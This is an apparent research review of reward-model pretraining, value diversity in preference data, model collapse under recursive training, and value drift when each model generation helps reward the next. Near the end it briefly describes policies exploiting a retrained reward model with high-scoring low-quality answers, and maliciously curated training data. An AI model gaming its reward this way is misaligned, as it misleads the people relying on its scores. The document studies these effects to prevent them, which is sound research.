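Training on only 11 million tokens of mathematical web pages improved a reward model built from Llama-3.2-3B by up to 7.7 points on RewardBench 2, with gains of up to 16.1 points on mathematics and 5.4 on safety. These are peak gains during training, and the final average was only 36.2%, where guessing gets roughly 25%. When Fan and colleagues split the pages only at the ends of sentences, the gain fell to 0.8 points. They attribute this to wrong continuations coming from unrelated pages and being too easy to reject.

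The web stage also prepared the model to learn from human labels. Training on the same set of curated preferences raised the safety score by 8.1 points when it started from the base model and by 24.4 when it started from the web-trained reward model. POLAR's pretraining, by contrast, did not measurably raise its harmlessness score.

These safety gains more likely came from the reward model making better use of what it already knew than from absorbing human values from the web, since pages about mathematics contain little moral advice. Fan and colleagues didn't measure values directly. Their method also rewards continuations that fit the opening, whether the opening is devout or secular. The reward model may therefore learn to match values to their context, which is useful, but it gets no general preference for devout or secular values.

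#### People against models

A more direct approach would be to score human writing above model writing, which would reward everything that models leave out. If people gave traditional answers to some request half the time and models did so 10% of the time, the ideal score for a traditional answer would be 2.2 points higher than for any other answer.

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* describes a test of this idea with image captions. A reward model that learned to prefer human captions to a model's captions of the same images scored 36% on a benchmark where random guessing scores 50%. When it chose among several captions, it tended to pick those that mentioned things that weren't in the picture. The two sets of captions differed in author, length and style as well as accuracy, and the reward model learned all those differences.

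The researchers did better by changing one detail of a human caption, such as the colour of a fence, and training the reward model to prefer the original. That works for facts, because the edit makes the caption false. Changing the values in a piece of advice doesn't make it wrong, so someone would still have to decide which version the model should prefer.

#### Forum votes

WorldPM, which Wang and colleagues pretrained on StackExchange votes, does use human judgements. Its values are those of the people who vote on a question-and-answer site with a strong technical side. Wang and colleagues chose that site by benchmark score. They trained trial models on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites:

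| Source of votes | Predicting human choices between chatbots | RewardBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| StackExchange | 62.8% | 84.4% |
| StackExchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 83.3% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 69.0% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 77.0% |

Votes on mathematics answers worked about as well as votes on answers in all subjects. Wang and colleagues conclude that general human preferences transfer between subjects. An equally good explanation is that these tests mostly reward clear, correct and relevant answers, which mathematicians also vote for. Reddit may well cover a wider range of people and opinions, but selecting data sources by benchmark score excluded it.

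As training data grew, WorldPM got steadily better at spotting flawed answers, and its larger versions got better at questions with known answers. More data didn't help on tests of subjective preference. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to style, because WorldPM's scores came to depend less on length while some of the test annotators preferred long answers. They controlled only for length and formatting, and they list cultural tendencies among the influences they couldn't isolate.

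A measurement in WorldPM suggests how well a reward model might learn minority preferences. Voters usually favoured the longer answer. Early in training, WorldPM was right about 82% of the pairs where the longer answer had won but only 57% of those where the shorter one had. Its accuracy on the second group improved slowly over most of the remaining training. If values behave like length, a reward model will learn the majority's values quickly and need far more data to learn the exceptions.

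Vote totals can also hide a minority completely. If 60% of voters prefer secular advice on every question, the secular answer will nearly always have more votes, and the training data will look unanimous. Recording each annotator's choice separately would at least preserve the 60–40 split.

### Writing preferences from surveys

Values surveys reach people whom forums and annotation companies miss. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) turned survey answers into about 500,000 preference examples representing 2,000 people, 100 from each of 20 countries. For each person and group of related survey questions, a language model wrote a realistic request, an answer that fits the person's stated values, and another that doesn't.

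The models kept much of the original variety. A simple classifier identified which of five countries a person came from 89% of the time using the survey answers and 78% of the time using the generated examples. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. This supports the view that models can write answers reflecting many different values but don't do so by default.

Agarwal and colleagues then trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B for five countries with DPO. This narrowed the gap between the models' answers and a separate set of national culture scores by up to 27.7% compared with strong alternatives. Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan also judged the new answers more typical of their country's values. However, the evaluators saw only the prompts on which the two models differed most. They also judged what was typical rather than what they preferred, so a model could learn a country's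 typical values and still fail the many people there who don't share them.

The country versions may be more useful for POLAR than the data, because they share a base model and differ mainly in the values they learned. POLAR's pretraining can detect that kind of difference.

### Which remedy should a developer choose?

The ranked answers used for fine-tuning are the best place to start, because the evidence applies most directly to them. Asking a model for answers that reflect diverse values requires few resources, and POLAR's fine-tuning set is tiny compared with its 3.6 trillion tokens of pretraining text. Developers should keep an ordinary answer in each set of answers, as Community Alignment does in the first turn of each conversation. Otherwise, annotators might have to choose among four exaggerated positions.

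Adding model families is a weaker remedy for missing values. Most of the 21 surveyed models leaned the same way, and drawing candidates from 21 models helped much less than giving one good instruction. New families are worth adding if a developer has measured that they express different values.

Reweighting the pool takes almost no effort, but it can't add a value that no model in the pool expresses. Drawing POLAR's seven families equally often would stop InternLM from dominating, but it would also cut the share of comparisons within a family from about 48% to 14%. The reward model could then do well by learning to recognise families. A developer could avoid this by balancing the families but still drawing both policies in a comparison from the same family half the time.

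Human text is a reasonable supplement to synthetic data. Web continuations seem to prepare a reward model for human labels, and votes record real judgements, but we still need to check whose writing or votes are included. Benchmark scores can't replace that check. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, two reward models with nearly equal scores on one benchmark differed by 6.4 points at detecting false descriptions.

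Human references could introduce values that models rarely express, but only if the reward model responds to those values. If pretraining and fine-tuning have left it unresponsive to religious values, for example, a religious reference won't earn a religious answer any extra reward. Having people write references for POLAR's 1.25 million reinforcement learning prompts would also be very expensive. It would be cheaper to let them choose the references from diverse model answers, as they already do in Community Alignment.

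Varied references don't guarantee varied answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that training a policy on a reward can amplify majority views even when the reward itself supports a broader range. Suppose 30% of the references for one kind of request are traditional, the rest are secular, and a candidate scores 1.5 points more for matching its reference. A secular answer then scores 0.6 points more on average than a traditional one. With β = 0.5, a policy that starts out giving traditional answers 5% of the time would end up giving them 1.6% of the time.

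The policy needs a way to tell which answer suits which person. If the prompt says that the user is religious and the reference fits that, the same reward would raise the share of traditional answers for such users from 5% to about 51%. Another option is to train a separate reward model on each group's preferences and draw on the models in turn. Both approaches need data on who preferred what, which vote totals don't include.

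## What happens when models are trained on models' outputs again and again?

Models trained repeatedly on generated text can lose variety and make more errors, which researchers call model collapse. Its severity depends mostly on whether the new text replaces the original data or is added to it. Pretraining a reward model on a pool's outputs adds only one round of such training, but the models in the pool may already have gone through several.

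### The simplest case

If you draw 100 values from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a variance of 1, fit a new normal distribution to them, draw 100 values from that one, and keep repeating the process, the variance shrinks on average. This happens because the usual maximum-likelihood fit measures spread around the sample's own mean, which is always a little closer to the sample than the true mean is. Each fit keeps on average (n − 1)/n of the previous variance, where n is the sample size. With n = 100, an average of 99% remains after one generation and about 37% after 100.

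A typical chain keeps less variance than the average, because a few chains keep a wide spread by chance and pull the average up. The median chain has only about 13% of its variance left. Correcting the fit for its bias keeps the average at 1 forever, but the median still falls to about 36%. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that even with the corrected fit, the variance eventually shrinks to zero with probability one. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging collapse by what happens to a single chain, because developers can't afford to train many chains and average them.

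Each fit also shifts the distribution's mean slightly at random, and over a long chain the shifts add up to about one original standard deviation. Separate chains end up with different means, so together they can keep the original variety even after each has lost nearly all of its own.

Rare values disappear first. If 1% of answers express some value, a sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing none of them. For a value found in 10% of answers, the chance is below 0.003%. In this simple model, a value that drops out can't come back, so if the process goes on long enough, only one value survives. Shumailov and colleagues show that each value's chance of being the survivor equals its original share. The 10% value therefore has a 90% chance of eventually disappearing, even though nothing in the process disfavours it. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) found in *Rate of Model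 Collapse in Recursive Training* that the time a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text.

Larger samples slow all of this down. With a million values per generation, 100 generations keep 99.99% of the variance on average. Language models can also lose variety because they can't represent every distribution and their training is imperfect. Sampling settings affect variety too. Cutting off the least likely 10% of a normal distribution once leaves 62% of the variance, about the same loss as 47 generations of refitting to 100 samples. POLAR's sampling cutoffs work on individual tokens, so the 62% figure doesn't apply to them, but one step with strict cutoffs can remove more variety than many steps without them.

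### The founding experiment

Shumailov and colleagues also tested language models in a 2024 *Nature* paper. They began with OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million weights, and fine-tuned it on a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each block of 64 tokens in the training text, the model then generated the next 64, producing a new dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, and so on for nine generations. They ran the whole experiment five times.

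They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, on real Wikipedia text. Lower perplexity is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles had cut it from 115 to 34. When later generations trained only on generated text, it rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance got only slightly worse. However, those models trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, which may explain part of the difference.

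The generated text became less varied, as later generations of models produced more text to which the original model assigned high probability. They also produced some text that the original model would never have generated.

OPT-125m was tiny even in 2024, and the experiment used beam search, which removes variety by itself because it looks for the most probable continuation. The experiment is better evidence that collapse can happen than of how fast it would happen in a modern model.

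Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, point out that the founding paper reports results under several definitions. *Context Collapse* (2026) counts eight definitions in their review, including a sharp rise in error, shrinking variance and the disappearance of particular kinds of data. The definition matters for learned values because a model could keep a low average error while losing the values of a small minority.

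### Replacing old data or adding to it

Developers don't usually throw away their old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested how much difference this makes. They trained chains of small language models (9 to 125 million weights) from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had generated the stories, so even the "real" data was synthetic. Each model then generated a dataset as large as the original.

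Error on held-out stories rose over the generations when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones, whatever the model size or sampling temperature. The larger amount of data doesn't fully explain the difference, because performance still got worse, though more slowly, in another version where each model trained on a growing but entirely synthetic dataset.

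A simple linear model shows why. Every generation makes fresh random errors, and under replacement the next generation inherits all of them. If data accumulate, the newest dataset is only 1/i of the total at generation i, so it contributes about 1/i² to the squared error. Over all generations, these contributions add up to a finite total of π²/6, or about 1.64. The table gives approximate squared errors, where 1 is the error of a model trained once on the original data.

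| Generation | New data replace old | Growing, fully synthetic data | New data join old |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| Limit | no limit | no limit | 1.64 |

In the middle column, larger datasets make each generation's new errors smaller, but later generations don't train on the original data, so the errors keep adding up. In the last column, the original data make up only a tenth of the total by generation 10, but that is still enough to limit the error.

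Gerstgrasser and colleagues argue that accumulation is closer to real practice, noting that Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. But a developer with a limited budget may train on only a sample of the accumulated data. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, consider this the most realistic case. Earlier work found that training on such a sample leads to gradual decline.

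Rare things can also disappear while the error stays bounded. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the test with a model that generates faces, adding data greatly slowed the decline. The later models still produced men and women, but seemingly no longer glasses or accessories. A minority value could disappear in the same way while the average error barely changed.

Some researchers are more pessimistic. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result by Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it. Part of the disagreement may be about the standard of comparison. In the linear model, the accumulated mixture's error is bounded, but at generation 100 it is 1.63, while training on 100 real datasets would give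 an error of about 0.01.

### Does a more varied set of models help?

In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) tested whether several models resist collapse better than one. They split a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. After each round, they pooled and shuffled the copies' outputs, then divided them equally among the copies again. They averaged the models' perplexity on real Wikipedia text over all the rounds.

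The best number of models depends on how long the chain runs and how large the models are. One model did best over the first two or three rounds, but four did best over ten. With models of about 350 million weights, 16 did best over ten rounds, and that was the largest number tested. Extending the main experiment to 20 rounds also raised the best number.

With 16 models, each trains on only a sixteenth of the data, so the design mixes the effect of using several models with the effect of training each on less data. Once the generated text is bad enough, training on less of it does less harm. In further tests that help separate the two effects, using two identical copies, each with the full dataset, didn't prevent collapse, while pairing an OPT model with GPT-2 worked better than pairing two models of the same kind. Differences between models therefore seem to help, but the study measured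 how well models predict Wikipedia, not which values they express.

### Do models that share text become alike?

Vu and colleagues gave three copies of OPT-350m different specialities: science exam questions, school mathematics, and general school science. Over 15 generations, the models trained on mixtures of their original data and text written by all three. When half the data was newly generated, the models improved at one another's tasks. In one example, a model's loss on another's speciality fell from about 3 to about 2, matching the specialist's. However, the three models ended up with nearly the same performance.

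Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, derive how far such convergence goes. Each model has its own real data and also trains on other models' text. Let λ be the weight on synthetic data relative to real data, and let μ measure how well connected the models are. If the links run equally in both directions and each model reproduces its training mixture accurately, then once the models settle down,

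variance between models ≤ variance between their real datasets / (1 + λμ)².

If every model draws equally on all the models, μ is 1. If half the data is also synthetic, λ is 1 and the variance between models falls to a quarter. If the models form groups with few links between them, so that μ is 0.1, up to 83% of the variance can remain. In experiments with four image generators, more synthetic data and denser links usually made the models more alike, which fits the general pattern.

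*A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (Liu and Han, 2026) tests whether a dominant developer pulls other developers' models towards its own style. The study used eight open models from six organisations, with 1 to 3 billion weights each. In each of five generations, the models wrote a shared pool of 2,100 texts, and every model then trained on that pool, starting from its original weights. Microsoft's Phi-2 wrote between 12.5% and 90% of the pool.

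The other models never ended up closer to Phi-2 than they did when all eight contributed equally. Phi-2 mainly affected how fast they changed. When it wrote 90% of the pool, the group was about 2.6 generations behind the equal-share group after five generations, probably because Phi-2 itself changed slowly. When Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B wrote half the pool, it didn't slow the others at all. Filling half the pool with human text also slowed the models, reducing their total change by 42%.

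The sampling settings, rather than the dominant model, determined which way the style changed. With equal shares, the rate of common words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand because the settings penalised repeated words. Without those penalties, the rate rose and the models started repeating themselves.

Whether the eight models became more alike depended on the embedding used to compare them. The distance between models fell by about four-fifths under one embedding and stayed flat under another. Liu and Han also note that restarting each generation from the original weights keeps a supplier's influence from building up, so a dominant model might have more influence if training continued from one generation to the next.

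### Which models collapse?

Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, study the question mathematically, using a graph whose arrows show which models learn from which. A group of models that learn only from one another will collapse if it has no stable source anywhere upstream, meaning real data or a model that no longer changes. Any model that keeps learning from that group will also collapse.

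A model can therefore collapse even when it trains mostly on human data, if the rest keeps coming from an unstable group. It can also train entirely on synthetic text without collapsing, provided all of its sources are stable. The proofs cover linear regression and a broad class of statistical estimators over an unlimited number of rounds, so they give little indication of how much a few rounds would damage a large language model.

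### How much training text do machines write?

Machine-written text is now common online, but its share of training data is mostly unknown. Liu and Han cite a 2025 study by the web-analytics company Ahrefs, whose detector found some AI-generated content in 74.2% of 900,000 new English web pages. A page with one generated paragraph would count, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the text machines wrote, and detectors make mistakes. Vu and colleagues cite an estimate of up to 40% for sites such as Quora, and other work suggesting lower levels elsewhere.

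Developers could disclose how much of their own models' training data was generated by models, but few do. Vu and colleagues reviewed the documentation of well-known models and found that OpenAI gave no information about GPT-4's training data. The report on Llama 3 says that much of the model's data came from the web, but not how much of that web data was model-generated.

Some developers use synthetic text on purpose. Wei and colleagues point to Microsoft's Phi-3, which relied heavily on text from larger models and performed well for its size. *It's All Training* (2026) presents a fully synthetic recipe for training a language model. Leading models have kept improving as synthetic text has spread, so they have not collapsed as the model in the founding experiment did. Developers filter their data and choose strong models to write it, steps that the simple experiments leave out.

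Better performance doesn't rule out a loss of variety. But the clearest losses so far, such as Olmo 3's, arose during post-training, so they aren't evidence that machine-written web pages are making base models' outputs less varied.

### What carries over to reward models

In pretraining, POLAR learned directly from the outputs of the pool's 184 models, and nothing it learned fed back into them, so its errors couldn't build up from one generation to the next. The pool was a stable source in Wu and colleagues' sense. Their theorem applies only by analogy, though, because it concerns a learner that tries to reproduce its sources, while POLAR learns to tell them apart.

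Reward pretraining can also lose rare cases, because any training set is a finite sample. POLAR's 3.6 trillion tokens amount to well over 100 million comparisons, so a kind of answer that the pool writes once in a million attempts would still appear hundreds of times. Chance alone would rarely remove it, though the sampling cutoffs could. GRAM's first stage used only 400,000 pairs of answers, so the same kind of answer would have a 45% chance of never appearing. GRAM also learns to write answers, which makes it more like the models in these experiments.

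Convergence between models matters for POLAR because it could shrink the differences that pretraining relies on. Suppose half the models would show a trait 90% of the time if they trained only on their own real data, and the other half 10% of the time. If every model instead takes half its data equally from one another's text, the formula from Wei and colleagues brings the rates to 70% and 30%. In POLAR's ideal score, the advantage for matching the reference on the trait falls from 1.52 to 0.32. This example combines two idealised calculations, and nobody has measured whether successive releases of real models have converged this way. The effect would come from how the models in the pool were trained, not from the reward model's own training.

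The bell curve's shrinking variance is only an analogy, because a reward model outputs scores and has no distribution of texts to narrow. The nearest equivalent would be a growing number of blind spots, which none of these experiments measured. The pool sizes that worked best for Hodel and West don't transfer either. In their first round, a single model did best, but POLAR can't train on a pool of one because it would have nothing to compare. Fine-tuning on several models' outputs is a closer comparison, since it also takes one step. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) did this with twelve source models, and Hodel and West cite it among the evidence that more varied data can reduce collapse. The models it trained, however, write text instead of judging it.

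The advantage of adding data suggests that developers should keep older models in the pool when newer ones arrive. Older models were probably trained on less machine-written text, so they may preserve differences that newer models have lost. However, the reward model could then use differences in skill as a shortcut, unless developers paired models of similar ability.

If a policy trained with the reward model joins the next pool, the reward model also affects which kinds of text survive, so how well it judges text matters too. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) argues that a perfect judge could keep repeated training stable, while one that counts only a narrow range of data as good would speed up the loss of variety.

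## How could values drift when each generation helps to reward the next?

Value drift is a directional change in learned values from one model generation to the next. It could happen if a reward model favours a trait, the policy it trains shows more of that trait, and the policy's text then helps to train the next reward model. In experiments, repeated selection can spread a trait from a minority of outputs to nearly all of them. Repeated copying without selection usually leaves traits unchanged or weakens them. No one appears to have run the full loop with a pretrained reward model such as POLAR.

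### Which links exist?

The loop has three links:

1. A pool of language models supplies the text that trains a reward model. Dou and colleagues did this for POLAR.
2. The reward model trains a policy. POLAR-7B has trained several, including Intern-S1.
3. The policy, or text it wrote, enters the next pool. For POLAR this is a supposition, since no one seems to have built a second pool.

Practices similar to the third link exist. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) note in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* that earlier models already write or rank the candidate answers in post-training. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) describe two public image datasets in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. JourneyDB contains images that users of the generator Midjourney picked for enlargement, typically one out of four. LAION-Aesthetics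 includes generated images that a reward model selected after learning from human ratings, and developers can use this dataset to train new image generators.

### A trait that the reward favours

Suppose 20% of a policy's answers show some trait, and the reward model scores those answers higher by half of β, the strength of the KL penalty. Under the formula for the best policy, one generation of training multiplies the trait's odds by e^0.5, or about 1.65. If the next generation starts where this one ended and the reward stays the same, the odds after t generations are

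odds(t) = 0.25 · e^(t/2).

The table compares this case with three others. In the second column, each generation starts from an even mixture of the previous policy and the original one. In the third, each generation starts from the original model.

| Generation | Starts from the last policy | Starts from a half-and-half mixture | Starts from the original | Reward blind to the trait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
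| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% | 29% | 20% |
| 3 | 53% | 38% | 29% | 20% |
| 5 | 75% | 42% | 29% | 20% |
| Limit | 100% | 43% | 29% | 20% |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the same reward can produce either a takeover or a single small step, depending on what carries over between generations.

Chance also changes the share, as it does when models collapse without selection, but in no consistent direction. If each generation learned from 10,000 answers and the reward didn't depend on the trait, the share would typically change by about 0.9 percentage points over five generations. Larger samples would reduce this random change but wouldn't slow the drift from 20% to 75%. A shared reward would also push separate developers' models in the same direction.

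A measure of diversity could miss the drift. Two random answers differ on the trait 32% of the time at the start and 37% of the time after five generations, so the answers have become slightly more varied while their values have changed a great deal. Variety falls later, and by generation ten two answers differ only 5% of the time.

### Would POLAR's reward keep pushing one way?

A constant push is a strong assumption for POLAR because its score depends on the reference. Suppose half the pool shows the trait in 30% of answers and the other half in 10%. Under the derived ideal pretrained score, an answer with the trait scores 0.29 higher than one without it when the reference shows the trait, and 0.08 lower when the reference doesn't. These effects cancel if about 22% of references show the trait, close to the pool's average of 20%. If 60% of references show it, the answer with the trait scores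 0.14 higher on average, which is half of β when β is 0.28.

In this idealised case, the push would weaken as the trait spread through later pools, and values would almost stop drifting towards the references once the trait was about as common in the pool as in the references.

The finished reward model may behave differently, since human rankings change the score and real training is imperfect. Suppose it measures general similarity, adding β to the score whenever an answer matches its reference on the trait, and that the latest policy writes the references. Over three generations, a trait at 20% would then fall to 12%, 6% and 3%, while one at 80% would rise to 97%, even though no annotator preferred the majority habit.

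Researchers could test which description fits POLAR better by using the published model to score answers with and without a trait against references with and without it. They would not need to train anything.

### Retraining on selected outputs

Ferbach and colleagues analysed a loop in which a model generates several candidates, someone picks one, and the next model trains only on the picks. If people choose among very many candidates, each round multiplies an output's probability by e^reward and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Under this condition, t rounds have the same effect as one round of reinforcement learning in which the penalty for diverging from the original model has weight β = 1/t, so the penalty gets weaker with every generation.

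Fewer candidates slow this down. With a reward difference of 0.5, choosing between two answers at a time would take the trait that starts at 20% to 24% after one round and 45% after five, instead of 29% and 75%. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^reward rises each round by an amount that depends on the variance of e^reward, and that this variance eventually vanishes. The model ends up producing only outputs with the highest reward available at the start.

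They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, the image generator made 50,000 pictures and was retrained on 2,500 of them, selected by simulated choices. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the picture showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes came to dominate the generated pictures within ten rounds.

A second reward is more worrying for values. It measured the classifier's confidence in whichever class it predicted, so it wasn't designed to favour any class. The classes still became increasingly uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. A reward for clear writing could similarly make some viewpoints more common if the reward model scored them as easier to read. When real photographs made up two-thirds of the training data, the classes stayed roughly even and the average reward still rose before levelling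 off.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let the chooser's preferences move towards whatever the model produced. When the chooser initially preferred aeroplanes, their share rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. Cats became dominant instead when the initial preference was for cats. With 90% real photographs in each round, both runs stayed close to an even mix.

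This is good evidence about selection but weak evidence about changing tastes, because preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round, and the model was already moving towards what the chooser liked. The theorem's guarantee of a single stable outcome is also far narrower than the experiment suggests. With the experiment's settings, it covers only synthetic shares below about one in ten billion, although Wei and colleagues say that larger shares can work in practice.

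### Does copying alone amplify a bias?

Drift can also come from the learner's own assumptions. Psychologists study this as iterated learning, in which each person or model learns from examples the previous one produced. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) restates the basic result that a chain of ideal Bayesian learners eventually reflects the learners' prior assumptions instead of the original data.

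For example, suppose each learner sees 100 answers and has a prior belief equivalent to seeing ten more, half of them with the trait. If 20 of the 100 answers show the trait, the learner estimates a rate of 25/110, or 23%. After five learners the average is 31%, and eventually it reaches 50%. With 10,000 answers per learner, it would barely move from 20% in five generations. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, by Ren, Guo and colleagues, applies this theory to language models. According to Roe and colleagues, it proves that repeated training amplifies biases in the prior. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) traces such biases to the way models learn, including a pull towards frequent forms that comes from next-token training.

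The broadest test on language models found much less amplification than this theory might suggest. Roe and colleagues gave Qwen3 and Llama 3 models one of seven traits, including flattery, cynicism about people and superstitious optimism. They trained each later model on its predecessor's outputs, and GPT-4o-mini rated the trait on a scale up to 100. They counted a run as amplifying if a model in the fourth generation or later scored at least 15 points higher than the first trained model.

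When the models learned from documents, 12 of 270 runs met this standard. Learning from chat answers gave similarly rare and fragile results. In one setting, superstitious optimism grew when the first model had 24 training examples but almost disappeared when it had 26. None of ten reruns of an amplifying case with new random seeds reproduced the amplification. With 250 or more examples per generation, a mystical tone stayed about the same, which fits the idea that plentiful data outweighs the learner's prior.

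Preference training gave a different result. Roe and colleagues used DPO to make each model prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's. When each generation continued from the last one's weights, traits often grew until they were extreme. The answers stayed fairly coherent, though their sentences became much shorter. The growth mostly disappeared when each generation restarted from the original weights, much as in the third column of the table above.

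The DPO experiment assumes that someone always prefers the newest model, so it shows what effect such a preference can have but not how common it is. The study also used only 12 questions per trait and small datasets. Still, it is good evidence against the idea that any bias in generated text must keep growing.

Some biases grow through copying. Roe and colleagues cite earlier work in which a political bias grew as GPT-2 trained repeatedly on its own articles. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) measured the gap between models' performance for men and women when identifying people's occupations from short biographies. The gap stayed at roughly 11 to 13 when models trained on human-written text. When they trained on synthetic text, the gap generally widened over the generations, and this happened before scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell significantly, so a developer watching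 only general benchmarks could notice the problem late.

The decoding method also affects drift. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) tracked toxic language and repeated quotation marks over rounds of retraining and found that both were more stable with top-p sampling than with beam search.

### When does a model acquire its values?

If a reward model barely changes a policy's values, values will drift slowly from one generation to the next. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models through post-training. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

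Supervised fine-tuning had the clearest effect. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, raised its share of supportive answers by 15 points. These shifts matched the stances in the data, where 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. A model can therefore learn another model's stances from ordinary training answers, without a reward model.

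Bhatia and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they say that preference training on two standard datasets then caused little or no drift. With one dataset, training with PPO, the algorithm Dou and colleagues used with POLAR, raised support on climate change by 20 points. But the changes on most other topics were smaller, and the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually expressed similar values, so the training did little to reward one value over another.

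To test a clearer signal, they had a large Qwen model write one supportive and one opposed answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When training favoured the supportive answers on immigration, the change in support depended heavily on the method:

| Method | Change in support |
| --- | --- |
| PPO, with a separate reward model | 0 points |
| SimPO, a variant of DPO without a starting policy to compare against | +15 points |
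| DPO | +53 points |

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the PPO result to the KL penalty, and a weaker penalty allowed larger changes. So the toy model's push of half of β may be too strong for a typical round of PPO. With a tenth of that push, the trait would reach only 24% after five generations. Developers who drop the penalty, as some do for tool-using agents, lose this protection against drift.

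The study covers models with up to 8 billion parameters, but the pattern may hold in larger ones. Bhatia and colleagues cite a later report that supervised fine-tuning also drives the safety properties of Google's Gemini. In the loop, the text that earlier models write for fine-tuning is therefore at least as important to monitor as the reward.

### What happens as a reward model ages?

POLAR's pool dates from December 2023 to 2025, and POLAR's weights have not changed since. But it has scored newer models, including GPT-5.2 in the peer-review study. The pool contains no examples of habits that appeared later, so pretraining gives POLAR no direct guidance about them.

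No one seems to have measured POLAR's accuracy on successive generations of models. The closest evidence comes from *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which trained language models to judge which of two answers to a competition mathematics problem is correct. Some judges learned from the answers of older, weaker models, such as Gemma 2 and Qwen2, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems. Others learned from newer, stronger models, such as Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, which solved 42% to 50%.

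Across three base models and three training methods, every judge trained on older models' answers was less accurate on newer models' answers. Even if newer models make mistakes that are harder to spot, that can't be the whole explanation, because judges trained on newer answers were more accurate on the same answers, by up to 7.6 percentage points. Most of these newer judges also did worse on old answers than on new ones, which suggests that familiarity matters as well as difficulty.

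The newer and older groups differed partly in size, since the newer one included models with up to 70 billion weights. The judges also assessed whether mathematics answers were correct, so the results are little evidence of how quickly a reward model's grasp of values becomes outdated. POLAR may become outdated more slowly because developers can give it new references without retraining it, provided it responds to what is new in them.

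For two of the three base models, a judge trained further on new answers did almost as well on those answers as a new judge trained on them from scratch. The updated judges were also more robust to the change between old and new answers.

Updating the reward model during training also carries a risk. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) studies a reward model that retrains on data from the policy it rewards. The policy finds low-quality answers that score well, and feedback on those answers reinforces the reward model's errors. The paper's remedy is to train the policy in a way that accounts for the policy's effect on the reward model's next update. This prevented the problem in tests that included a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

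POLAR's pretraining labels record which model wrote each output, so a policy can't corrupt them by earning undeserved high scores. But adding that policy to the next pool could still change which differences between models the pool contains. A developer has to choose between an old pool that misses new behaviour and a new one that the old reward model helped to shape. Adding newer models that weren't trained with POLAR to the existing pool would reduce both problems.

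### What could stop or reverse it?

Adding human data is the best-tested way to limit drift, but which data is added matters as well as how much. Wei, Xie and colleagues wanted four of ten image classes to each keep at least 8% of the output. With 50% real photographs, spread evenly over the classes, all four fell short, at 5.9% to 7.7%. With only 33% real photographs, chosen to protect those four classes, all four met the target, at 8.4% to 11.3%, at slightly higher cost. Similarly, a developer worried about losing religious or traditional answers might do better with a small set of such answers than with a larger general sample of human writing.

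Fresh human judgements help only if they are reasonably independent of the models. Wei, Xie and colleagues cite experiments in which biased writing assistants changed their users' opinions. Annotators who use chatbots every day may come to prefer the chatbots' habits, and their new rankings would then reinforce the drift. Deliberate manipulation is another problem. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that adding a limited amount of real data didn't protect an image generator from malicious selection.

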